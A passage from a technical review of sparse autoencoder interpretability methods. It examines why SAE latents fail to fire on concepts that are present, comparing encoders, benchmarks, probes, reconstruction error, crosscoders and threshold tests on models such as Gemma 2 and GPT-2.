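At small sizes, by contrast, TopK learned accurate directions but often activated the wrong latents. With 100 concepts, its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and 90% were close to a true direction. Yet only 49% of the latents it activated belonged to concepts that were present. Because it activated about ten latents on inputs with ten concepts, it must also have missed about half of the concepts present.

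Many of these concepts must have had a suitable latent that stayed at zero while the wrong latents were selected. The limit k matched the true number of concepts, so it wasn't too low. The ranking was wrong, probably because so many overlapping concepts interfered with each other.

A FISTA search using the TopK dictionary could recover much of what was missing, reaching an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations of concepts. TopK's own encoder reached 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiment that varied the amount of data, which also used 100 concepts with ten active. These scores come from different experiments, and the lower one was measured on familiar combinations, but the difference is too large to dismiss. For TopK at this size, the encoder seems to account for more of the loss than the dictionary does.

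The paper is inconsistent about whether this continues at larger sizes. Its text says that TopK loses its dictionary advantage at 5,000 concepts, but a figure caption reports cosine similarity above 0.9 at every size. With 5,000 concepts, only 3% of the latents that TopK activated were correct. Most of that failure came from the encoder if the caption is right, but from the dictionary if the text is right.

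With 5,000 concepts, ReLU SAEs activated about 120 latents, of which 0.9% were correct, so they found about one of the ten concepts present. This score mixes encoder and decoder errors, although the paper treats it as a measure of the encoder alone. The paper pairs latents with concepts by their decoder directions, and at a similarity of 0.2 to 0.35, a latent barely represents its paired concept.

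A stronger encoder can also fail when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. In a small test with three concepts in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on inputs containing concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, then tested them on inputs containing concepts 1 and 3. An encoder with an extra layer of 256 units gave almost perfect codes for the training combinations, but it assigned every new input to a combination it had seen before, so each code was missing at least one of the two concepts. FISTA with a suitable dictionary doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't learn which concepts usually occur together.

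### When two codes are equally good

The comparison with a search assumes that each activation has a single best sparse code, which isn't true of every dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has latents for two perpendicular unit vectors, d₁ and d₂, and a third latent for the unit vector halfway between them. Two codes then reconstruct the activation d₁ + d₂ exactly. One activates the first two latents at 1, and the other activates only the third at about 1.41. A TopK rule with k = 2 allows both, so whether the first latent is silent depends on which code the encoder uses.

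Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove a general version of this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. For some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can therefore differ in which concepts they detect in the same input.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, rules out this ambiguity with the restricted isometry property. A dictionary D has this property if, for every sufficiently sparse code z,

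(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where δ is a number below 1. In other words, the dictionary may not stretch or shrink sparse codes very much. If two codes with at most k active latents gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero values and D would map it to zero. The inequality forbids this when it holds for all codes with up to 2k non-zero values. The example violates it, since D turns the difference between the two codes into zero.

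Checking every combination of latents is impractical for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues require the inequality only for combinations that come from pairs of observed codes. They show that codes are then nearly the same across training runs if the data also meets certain conditions. One is that, for each latent, two random inputs sometimes share only that latent.

Strict hierarchies break this condition if each concept has its own latent. Any two inputs that contain "short" also share "starts with S", so the "short" latent is never the only one they have in common. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the correct code in the situation where absorption occurs. Where it does apply, it only concerns agreement between training runs, and two SAEs can agree on a code that doesn't match the true concepts.

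### Enough width, but no matching latent

Even with two latents per concept, the SAEs in Plascencia's study matched only 3.6% of the concepts. Each match required a separate latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. With one latent per concept and half of the possible parent-child pairs linked, the average match rate never exceeded 0.5% across a hundredfold range of L1 penalties.

Increasing the width produced more close matches, but the penalty mattered more by a less strict measure, the median concept's best cosine similarity. That similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across the penalties, while doubling the width raised it from 0.57 to 0.71.

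Plascencia also trained 3,300 SAEs with a faster, more standard method, covering 165 combinations of penalty, width and hierarchy. None recovered the whole dictionary, and the best combination matched 4.6% of the concepts on average. In the one setting where Plascencia tested longer training, doubling it raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729, so insufficient training was not the cause there.

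At the penalty used for the width comparison, the 256-latent SAEs activated about 78 latents for inputs that contained about six concepts. The count includes extremely small values, but it fits with the low match rates, because the SAEs spread each concept over many latents.

A common test for limited capacity is to train a wider SAE and see whether the missing concept appears. In these experiments, widening the SAE recovered some concepts even though the original had one latent per concept. More latents may give training more chances to find a direction, so an improvement with width doesn't prove that the narrower dictionary was full. The evidence comes from one set of concept directions and an older SAE design, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

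### A larger benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built artificial data that more closely resembles what researchers expect in language models. The data has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per input. The most common concept occurs in up to 40% of inputs and the rarest in about 0.05%. Of the concepts, 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific concept can appear only with its parent, and many concepts are also weakly correlated. The SAEs trained on 200 million examples, so even the rarest concept appeared about 100,000 times.

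The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the concept whose direction it matches best, and calculates its precision and recall. In every design tested, raising L0 from 15 to 45 increased recall and reduced precision, as in the spelling task. Lowering a threshold would have the same effect, but each L0 setting required a new SAE, so differences in the learned directions may have contributed.

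All the SAEs had 4,096 latents, so the results don't show what changing the width would do. There were 16,384 concepts, so at least 12,288 of them had no latent of their own. These concepts don't count toward the recall scores, because the benchmark scores only the concept that each latent matches best. The average recall can therefore be high even when most concepts have no latent. Limited width can still affect the scores indirectly, through feature hedging.

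The best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same activations reached 0.974, with a recall of 0.968, so the concepts were easy to read from the activations. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the probes learned from labels and covered only the 4,096 most common concepts.

The designs ranked differently on reconstruction and detection. Matryoshka SAEs had the best detectors but reconstructed the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other on both. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before selecting the next, had the best reconstructions but poor detectors.

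Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the concepts overlapped more, and matching-pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but had lower F1 scores. The researchers conclude that these SAEs used chance overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction instead of learning the concepts. A more powerful encoder can therefore make the dictionary worse if both train together to reduce reconstruction error. Replacing the encoder after training does not have this effect, because the dictionary is already fixed.

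O'Neill and colleagues had more encouraging results on GPT-2 Small with an encoder that had a hidden layer. Automatically written descriptions of its latents predicted their activity with a median F1 of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for an ordinary SAE. But a latent can be easy to describe without matching a concept the model uses, and there is no list of GPT-2's true concepts to check it against.

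The benchmark's standard data contains few faint examples, which are the ones a threshold is most likely to silence. Concepts have an average strength between 4 and 5, usually with a much smaller spread. When the researchers increased the standard deviation from 0.5 to 10, F1 fell for every design, which they attribute to weak signals being hard to distinguish from interference. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because the paper's definition counts a concept as present even when its strength is set to zero and no detector could find it in the activation. At the largest spread, the data generator does this to about a third of the strengths, which would otherwise be negative.

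### From artificial data to language models

The studies differ greatly in how difficult they make the problem. A search needs roughly 2k·ln(N/k) dimensions to recover k active concepts out of N, if we use the factor of 2 that Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in their simulations. In d dimensions, the typical interference on a latent is about √(k/d) times the strength of one concept, as in the earlier estimate for random directions.

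| Study | Concepts | Active | Dimensions | Needed for a search | Relative interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, main tests | 16 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 0.61 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, small test | 100 | 10 | 47 | 46 | 0.46 |
| Plascencia, no hierarchy | 256 | 8 | 64 | 55 | 0.35 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 34 | 768 | 420 | 0.21 |

The first three settings are near or beyond the limit, and interference there is severe for one-pass encoders. Relative interference was only 0.15 in the earlier example of 50 active concepts in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. If 50 is a realistic guess, the small experiments exaggerate how often interference silences a latent. But nobody knows how many concepts are active in a language model, and related concepts overlap more than random ones, so the true interference could be higher.

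SAE recovery rates vary just as much. Plascencia's ReLU SAEs matched fewer than 5% of the concepts, while the TopK SAE in the experiment Lamsiyah and colleagues describe recovered nearly all of its concepts at the better of two settings of k. A recovery rate from one artificial dataset therefore can't be used to estimate the rate for a language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum test. Every concept in it is a linear direction, as SAEs assume, so they argue that an SAE design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. This is reasonable if the benchmark's other settings are no harder than in real models. They estimate that its directions overlap about as much as a billion concepts would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of concepts, correlations or hierarchies to use. Real models may also contain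 curved features or other structures that the benchmark leaves out.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested their method on two language models, using eight text classification tasks. They trained one classifier on each method's codes and another directly on the activations.

| Model | DL-FISTA | SAE | Classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

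On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight tasks and the direct classifier on six. On Pythia, the differences were about the size of the variation between runs. The ranking is consistent with the artificial experiments, but these tests don't show whether the dictionary or the inference is responsible, because DL-FISTA differs from an SAE in both and the team didn't repeat the encoder swap on either model. Each classifier can also combine many latents, so it may succeed even when the latent for the relevant concept is silent.

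## Checks against probes, supervised dictionaries and the reconstruction error

With a real language model, researchers have no true dictionary to compare an SAE with, but they can label texts for a concept and test whether the activations separate the texts that contain it from those that don't. If the activations contain no information about the concept, the SAE can't learn a feature for it.

### Probing the activation and the code

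A linear probe on raw activations learns a direction w and scores each activation x as w·x. A probe on SAE codes learns weights for latent values instead. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a version that uses only the k latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept. The two probes can agree or disagree in four ways.

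| Probe on activations | Probe on SAE codes | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The code contains the concept, though perhaps not in the expected latent |
| Works | Fails | The SAE lost the concept, or spread it over more than k latents |
| Fails | Fails | The layer doesn't encode the concept linearly at this token, or the labels are too few or too noisy |
| Fails | Works | The concept isn't linear in the activation, but the encoder's cut-offs make it readable |

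The result in the last row can occur even though the code contains nothing that wasn't in the activation. In the earlier example, a direction has "male" at one end and "female" at the other. No single cutoff along it detects "mentions someone's gender", but an SAE with a latent for each end makes the task easy.

Because a probe can combine several latents, its success doesn't show that any one of them predicts the feature on its own. Limiting the probe to one latent (k = 1) is a stricter test, but a failure is harder to interpret. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in reconstructed particle directions with an AUROC of 0.925 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), yet no single latent passed the validation tests for that task. However, the probe was trained on labels and used all 256 dimensions.

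A probe's good score on the code is also weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept in training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary of 16,000 directions without training on any activations. It built them from a model's unembedding matrix, which converts final activations into word predictions. On document classification, probes on this dictionary reached 92% to 100% of the above-chance accuracy of probes on a trained SAE.

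### What 113 tasks show

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. It used Gemma 2 9B activations at the last token of each text and SAEs from Gemma Scope.

In one study, researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each task, first from five kinds of classifier on the activations and then from the same five plus SAE probes. The SAE probe was chosen for 14 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no benefit on average when training examples were scarce, classes were uneven or labels were wrong.

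Part of the gap between SAE probes and activation classifiers came from using only the last token, since a latent that is silent there may have fired earlier in the text. SAE probes on the last token beat the activation classifiers on 2.2% of the tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the activation classifiers could also use every token.

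SAE width made little difference to the probes, while a higher L0 improved them. This suggests that sparsity hides more of these concepts than a shortage of latents does, although SAEs that differed in L0 also had different dictionaries. Many of the tasks concern common properties of text, so the result is weak evidence about rare concepts, where width should matter most.

In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all, even though its automatic description read "mentions of living rooms". Its AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after the team translated the test sentences into French. Among 15 translations, the latent responded most strongly to the English.

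Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the latent itself doesn't generalize, so its description was too broad. This doesn't show how the SAE represents the concept in French. The SAE could have a separate latent for the French phrase, no latent for it, or one that stayed inactive because of its threshold. The AUC of a single latent can't distinguish these cases.

The labels used to check a latent can also be wrong. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammaticality judgments. When the team had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from the dataset's label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single latent matched the vote better than either an SAE probe with 128 latents or an ordinary probe. Scoring the latent against the original labels would have counted many correct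 responses as errors.

Probes can also succeed by detecting something that correlates with the labels instead of the concept the labels name, so a successful probe doesn't establish that the activations represent that concept. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a period, and an ordinary probe on the activations also relied on punctuation.

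### A reference dictionary built from labels

A probe tests one concept at a time. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, instead used labels to build a whole dictionary that could serve as a reference for what an SAE should have found. They chose a narrow task that earlier work had analyzed in detail, in which GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary".

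Three attributes describe such a prompt: the name that appears once (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. For each value v of an attribute, the team calculated a direction:

u_v = (average activation over prompts with value v) − (average activation over all prompts)

Adding three of these directions, one per attribute, to the overall average approximates any activation in the task. To check that the directions affect the model's answers, the team swapped one for another, such as the direction for "Mary" for that of another name. In more than 80% of the cases where the test was informative, the model gave the same answer as when the whole activation was replaced.

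Using this reference, Makelov and colleagues found a gap in SAEs they had trained on the task. The name that appears once and the repeated name are both present in one part of attention head L10H0, a component that copies information between tokens, and removing either had a similar effect on the model's answer. Yet the SAEs learned latents for many of the names that appear once and few for the repeated names. This gap, which the team calls feature occlusion, persisted across a wide range of dictionary sizes and L1 penalties.

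The directions for the repeated names were slightly shorter, so the team tested whether strength was responsible. They subtracted a growing fraction of the other names' directions from the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more repeated names got a latent. A concept's chance of getting a latent therefore depends on what else is in the activation, even if its own strength and frequency stay the same.

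A simple shortage of latents doesn't explain the gap, because the same SAEs used ten or more latents for the order of the names, which has only two values. Each of these latents fired on a small group of prompts with no obvious common meaning. In a toy model with two clusters of points, the researchers showed that a large enough SAE with many such latents can have a lower training loss than one with a single latent per cluster, whatever the L1 penalty. As with curved features, a dictionary can have too few latents for one concept because it uses far more than seem necessary for another.

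A score based on when latents fire can't distinguish a suppressed concept from one that has no latent. Makelov and colleagues counted a name as found if some latent detected it with an F1 score of at least 0.5. A latent that never fires on the wrong name but fires on only 30% of the right prompts has an F1 score of 0.46, so the name would count as missing even if the latent's direction were perfect.

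The reference also depends on which attributes people choose, and the researchers warn that a model may organize the same information differently. They studied one task in one small model, with ReLU SAEs that they hadn't tuned extensively. Still, a control experiment shows that their editing test measures something real, because SAEs with decoder directions frozen at random values did much worse at changing the model's answers than normally trained ones. SAEs that the team had trained on general web text did only about as well as the frozen ones.

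### Searching for the decoder direction

One can check whether a suitable latent exists by finding the highest cosine similarity between the concept's direction and any decoder direction in the dictionary. The latent doesn't have to fire for this check. Researchers use the same measure to match latents between training runs, as in *Beyond SAEs* (2026).

The best match in a large dictionary always has a similarity above zero, so it should be compared with the similarity expected by chance. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions have a typical similarity of 0.021. The largest of 16,384 such values is about four times that, so the best match in a random dictionary of that size has a similarity of about 0.08. With a million latents, it rises only to about 0.10.

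By this standard, even the latent for "short" in the spelling example stands out, with its similarity of 0.12 to the probe for S.

For real activations, however, 0.08 is too low. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and probes and decoder directions tend to lie where the variation is greatest. If they all lay within the same 100 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random matches would have a similarity of nearly 0.4. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports a related problem with a method for analyzing SAE errors, which worked on artificial activations made from real SAE directions but failed on activations made from random ones.

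A better baseline uses directions from the model itself. One can split texts into random groups, calculate a direction for each split exactly as for the concept, and record the best match each time. Directions for unrelated concepts give a second baseline, which also reflects the structure that meaningful directions share. A match counts as evidence only if it clearly exceeds both baselines.

A concept can have a latent even if its probe matches no decoder direction well, because the direction that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it may differ from the direction the concept adds to the activation. Suppose a concept raises two coordinates equally, but the second fluctuates three times as much for unrelated reasons. The best linear probe gives the second coordinate only a ninth of the first one's weight. The probe then has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with a decoder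 direction that matches the concept exactly. With thousands of dimensions, the similarity can be much lower.

A probe reads the activation the way an encoder does, so it's more natural to compare it with encoder directions. For decoder directions, a difference of averages like the one Makelov and colleagues used is a better choice. But this difference also includes every concept that tends to occur with the target, so an average for "text in French" probably contains some of "Paris".

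Several latents may also share the concept. For example, 16 latents might each cover "living room" in a different language. If their decoder directions are orthogonal and each covers an equal share of the texts, the average direction has a similarity of only 0.25 with each. With 150 latents, the similarity falls to about 0.08, the chance level for random directions, even though the dictionary covers the concept completely.

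### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error helps because it contains what the code failed to carry. For a fixed probe direction w, the score on the activation splits exactly into two parts:

w·x = w·x̂ + w·(x − x̂)

The first part is how much of the concept the SAE's output retains, and the second is how much remains in the error. The table shows the ideal case, where w is the concept's own direction, the concept has strength 1, and nothing else overlaps with it.

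| What happened | Score from reconstruction | Score from error | Matching decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent fired correctly | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| The sparsity rule silenced the latent | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| The concept has no latent | 0 | 1 | No |
| A more specific latent absorbed the concept | 1 | 0 | Yes, but that latent is silent |

The reconstruction error therefore distinguishes absorption from the other two kinds of silence, but telling a suppressed concept from a missing one requires the comparison with the decoder directions.

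In real SAEs, shrinkage and feature hedging produce scores between 0 and 1. The error on a single text also contains the unreconstructed parts of many other concepts. To isolate the concept's contribution, one can average the error over texts with the concept and subtract the average over similar texts without it. One can then look for a decoder direction that matches the difference.

The check should apply the original probe to the reconstruction error rather than train a new one on it. A classifier's AUC doesn't depend on the size of the signal, so if the SAE reconstructs 99% of a concept, a new probe could still learn to detect the remaining 1% and score very well. The SAE would then appear to have missed the concept entirely.

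### How much of the error comes from missing concepts?

Engels and colleagues tried to divide the whole error into its sources without using labels. In their model of an activation, some concepts have latents, others don't, and a dense remainder doesn't fit into a few directions at all. The error is then

x − x̂ = (concepts without a latent) + (mistakes on concepts with a latent) + (dense remainder)

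A concept missing from the dictionary contributes to the first error term, while a suppressed concept contributes to the second because the SAE gives it a value of zero when its true strength is above zero.

To estimate these terms, they used linear regression to predict the error from the activation. Concepts without a latent can be easy to predict this way if they have their own directions, whereas the encoder's mistakes depend on cut-offs, which aren't linear. The team calls the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. They applied the method to SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations.

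Regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for wider SAEs and those with a higher L0. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained in most cases. Shrinkage wasn't the main reason the error was predictable, because the predicted error pointed in a clearly different direction from the activation (a cosine similarity of about 0.5).

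In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAEs with a similar L0 grew wider, while the linear error shrank. Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking part to absent features, concepts that wider SAEs learn. The trend suggests that total error would level off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would remain at any width. This is an extrapolation beyond the SAEs they had, and in other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width.

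Further tests fit the idea that linear and nonlinear error are different kinds of error. For one SAE where the two were about equally large, the team trained a new SAE on each. The one trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for nonlinear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. Both differences are modest. Both kinds of error also affect the language model's predictions, which improved when either was added back to the reconstruction, roughly in proportion to its size.

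Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts does not cleanly separate missing latents from suppressed ones. If a latent's threshold lies above all but the strongest occurrences of its concept, the error includes the concept in full on nearly every input that contains it, and regression can predict it just as it predicts a concept without a latent. Consistent suppression would therefore count mostly as linear error. The dense remainder can also end up in either part. In a check with artificial noise, the team's estimates mostly tracked the right source, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90, but some dense noise leaked into the nonlinear estimate.

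Engels and colleagues also replaced the encoder with a search over the same dictionary. This lowered the share of unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. On each input, the search had to use exactly as many latents as the SAE had used, so it could swap latents but not add any. A strict limit on active latents could therefore still be keeping many of them silent, even though the search improved the reconstruction only slightly.

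### A false absence in crosscoders

In one well-documented case, researchers mistook an effect of the sparsity penalty for the real absence of a concept. They used crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model derived from it. Each latent has one activation shared by both models but a separate decoder vector for each. If the base model's vector has zero length, the latent contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction. These researchers took this as a sign that the concept was new in the chat model.

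Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which an L1 penalty can produce such a latent for a concept that both models share. With latent value f and decoder lengths ‖d_base‖ and ‖d_chat‖, the penalty for one latent is proportional to

f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes the weaker of the two contributions. As in soft thresholding, if λ is 1 and a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the best contributions are 0.5 and 0. The base direction disappears, so the concept remains in the base model's reconstruction error.

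In latent decoupling, other latents represent the concept in the base model. If both decoder lengths are 1, one shared latent with a value of 1 adds a penalty of 2λ, the same as two exclusive latents, one for each model. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent. The team found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one for each model, with a cosine similarity of 1.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. They take a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model and find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations h_base:

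β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖², summed over many texts x

They divide this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the concept, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They repeat the calculation with the base model's error in place of its activations to detect complete shrinkage, and with its reconstruction to detect decoupling.

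The team trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, both with an L0 of 100. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, far more than the BatchTopK crosscoder did. Most of these L1 latents failed the test. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of clearly shared latents. With BatchTopK, the error ratios were close to zero, and most latents that looked exclusive passed.

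BatchTopK avoids both incentives. It has no penalty that shrinks a decoder direction, and it limits how many latents can be active, so using two exclusive latents instead of one shared latent takes up an extra place. When the team compared 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, more of BatchTopK's latents passed at every cut-off they tried.

An intervention confirmed that the test picks out latents that affect the chat model's predictions. The researchers added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. For BatchTopK, the half of the latents that looked most exclusive by decoder length closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. For L1, decoder length didn't identify the useful latents, but Latent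 Scaling did, and those latents worked almost as well as BatchTopK's.

The evidence comes mainly from the middle layers of small models. Even a latent that passes the test may not represent a new concept, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now appears in different situations. The test also doesn't carry over directly to a silent latent in an ordinary SAE. Latent Scaling uses the latent's activity in one model to search for the concept in the other, and a silent latent has no activity. Labels would have to replace it, with a value of 1 for texts that contain the concept and 0 for the rest.

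## Tests on a trained autoencoder with its weights fixed

Suppose a search of the decoder directions finds a latent that seems to match a concept, but the latent stays silent on texts that contain the concept. Three tests can help show whether the sparsity rule is responsible. None of them retrains the SAE, so any latent that becomes active during a test was already in the dictionary.

### Reading the pre-activation

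The quickest test uses texts labelled by whether they contain the concept. It measures how well the latent's pre-activation separates the two groups, and how well its value after the sparsity rule does. AUC suits this comparison because it depends only on the order of the values, so a constant encoder bias doesn't affect it.

For a concept of strength 0.5 and interference of typical size 0.15, as estimated earlier for Gemma 2 2B, a latent with a threshold of 0.59 fires on 27% of the texts with the concept and on almost none of the others. Most texts in both groups therefore tie at zero, and the thresholded value has an AUC of only 0.64, compared with 0.99 for the pre-activation. The pre-activation's AUC is still 0.99 when we exclude every text on which the latent fires, which is a more direct check because only the silent cases remain.

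If the pre-activation doesn't separate the groups either, a lower threshold on this latent won't help. The dictionary may have no latent for the concept, the researcher may have picked the wrong latent, or absorption may have cancelled the signal before the threshold was applied.

The researcher has to choose the latent on one set of texts and test it on another. With 50 texts in each group, the AUC of a latent unrelated to the concept varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 65,536 such latents would reach about 0.75 by chance.

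It's also tempting to train a probe on all the pre-activations at once, but its success would prove nothing about the dictionary. An SAE usually has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so one can normally recover the activation x exactly from the pre-activations a:

x = W_enc⁺(a − b_enc) + b_dec

Here W_enc⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the encoder matrix, which undoes the encoder's multiplication. A linear probe on the vector a can therefore reproduce any linear probe on x. This is equally true of an encoder with random weights, which has learned no concepts.

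Even a single latent's pre-activation can wrongly suggest that the dictionary has a latent for a feature and the threshold is suppressing it. Suppose the dictionary has a latent for "wolf" but none for "dog", and the two directions have a dot product of 0.2 as before. A dog signal of strength 5 gives the wolf latent a pre-activation of 1, which is far above the typical interference but below a threshold of 1.2. The wolf latent's pre-activation then separates dog texts from texts without animals almost perfectly, while the latent stays silent on both, as a suppressed dog latent would. Testing the latent on wolf texts reveals the mistake, because it responds more strongly to them than to dog texts. Its decoder direction is further evidence, since its similarity to the dog direction is only 0.2.

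The test can also miss a latent that exists. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove that if a concept's direction partly overlaps with another's, no function of a single pre-activation can give the exact probability that the concept is present for every possible input. The proof assumes that each concept is either present or absent, independently of the others, and that the activation contains some random noise.

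The paper's example is a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely, and the sprinkler becomes less likely because rain already explains the lawn. You can't make that correction from the lawn alone. Similarly, how to interpret a dog reading depends on how much wolf is present. The theorem concerns exact probabilities and doesn't quantify how much accuracy a real latent loses. Still, a poor AUC is a reason to try a search over the dictionary before concluding that the latent is missing.

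### Lowering the threshold

A high AUC for a latent's pre-activation doesn't guarantee that a lower threshold would be useful. One can test this by lowering the threshold in steps and recording the latent's recall and precision at each. The table shows these values for the same concept of strength 0.5, assuming it occurs in one of every 1,000 tokens.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
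| 0.59 | 27% | 90% |
| 0.44 | 65% | 33% |
| 0.29 | 92% | 4% |

At the lowest threshold, the latent activates on nearly every occurrence of the concept, but 24 of every 25 activations are false positives, a precision of 4%. In a test set with equal numbers of texts with and without the concept, the same threshold would give a precision of 98%. The sweep therefore needs either a test set with a realistic share of texts containing the concept or a correction for the difference.

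Every latent reaches 100% recall if the threshold is low enough, so higher recall alone is not evidence that the threshold was suppressing the concept. The latent must also fire more often on texts with the concept than on comparable texts without it. If it does, and precision stays acceptable, the original threshold was too strict for this purpose. If it does, but precision collapses, as in the table, the latent carries some signal and the threshold was also blocking a lot of interference. If the latent starts firing at the same rate on both kinds of text, the sweep is not evidence that the threshold was hiding the concept.

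Unlike retraining at a higher L0, the sweep keeps the directions fixed, so the threshold alone accounts for any change in recall.

### Raising k and removing the competition

In a TopK SAE, the equivalent sweep raises k. A latent's rank on each input gives the k needed to activate it. If k is 32, a latent that ranks 40th would activate once k is raised to 40, but one that ranks 5,000th would stay silent at any practical k. The same control applies to ranks as to thresholds, because a latent that ranks 40th on every text would activate at that k whether or not the concept is present.

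A TopK latent can go silent even though its pre-activation hasn't changed. Suppose k is 3 and the word "shovel" gives latents for tools, gardens and metal pre-activations of 4, 3 and 2. In "yellow shovel", a latent for yellow has a pre-activation of 3.5. The metal latent now ranks fourth and goes silent, although its pre-activation is still 2. Bolik and colleagues note that TopK SAEs can't avoid such losses, since every latent that joins the active set has to displace another.

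Giving the trained SAE a fixed threshold removes this competition. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the threshold is the k-th largest pre-activation, averaged over many tokens. The table compares the two rules on two invented tokens with k = 2. The second-largest pre-activations are 4 and 1.6, so the threshold is their average, 2.8.

| Token | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | Fixed threshold keeps |
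|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 5, 4, 3.2, 1 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3.2 |
| Quiet | 3, 1.6, 0.5 | 3, 1.6 | 3 |

Both rules keep two latents per token on average, but the fixed threshold restores a latent on the crowded token and silences one on the quiet token. Average recall could hide both changes, so the rules need to be compared on individual tokens. If the silent latent fires under the fixed threshold, competition was the immediate cause of its silence. Otherwise, its pre-activation is low relative to the whole dataset.

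Yin and colleagues also derive how much the switch can change the reconstruction. If the threshold gives an average of exactly k active latents, the mean squared error of the two rules differs by at most

c · B · √Var(N)

N is the number of latents above the threshold on a token, and c is a constant. B measures how much the error reduction from adding the next-ranked latent varies around a typical value. The difference disappears when N equals k on every token, and the bound grows as N varies more across tokens. The bound limits the added reconstruction error but doesn't predict which concepts reappear.

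### Searching the same dictionary

One can also ignore the encoder and search for a better code using the same decoder directions, for example with matching pursuit, which selects one latent at a time. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses matching pursuit, but with a dictionary of stored activations, so its results don't show whether a latent in a trained SAE was suppressed.

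For a silent latent, it makes sense to run the search twice, first with at most as many latents as the SAE activated and then with more. If the missing latent appears in the first run, the encoder made a poor selection. If it appears only in the second, the limit on active latents was probably keeping it out. Either result needs a comparison with texts that don't contain the concept, because a search with enough latents will use almost any direction to reduce the remaining error.

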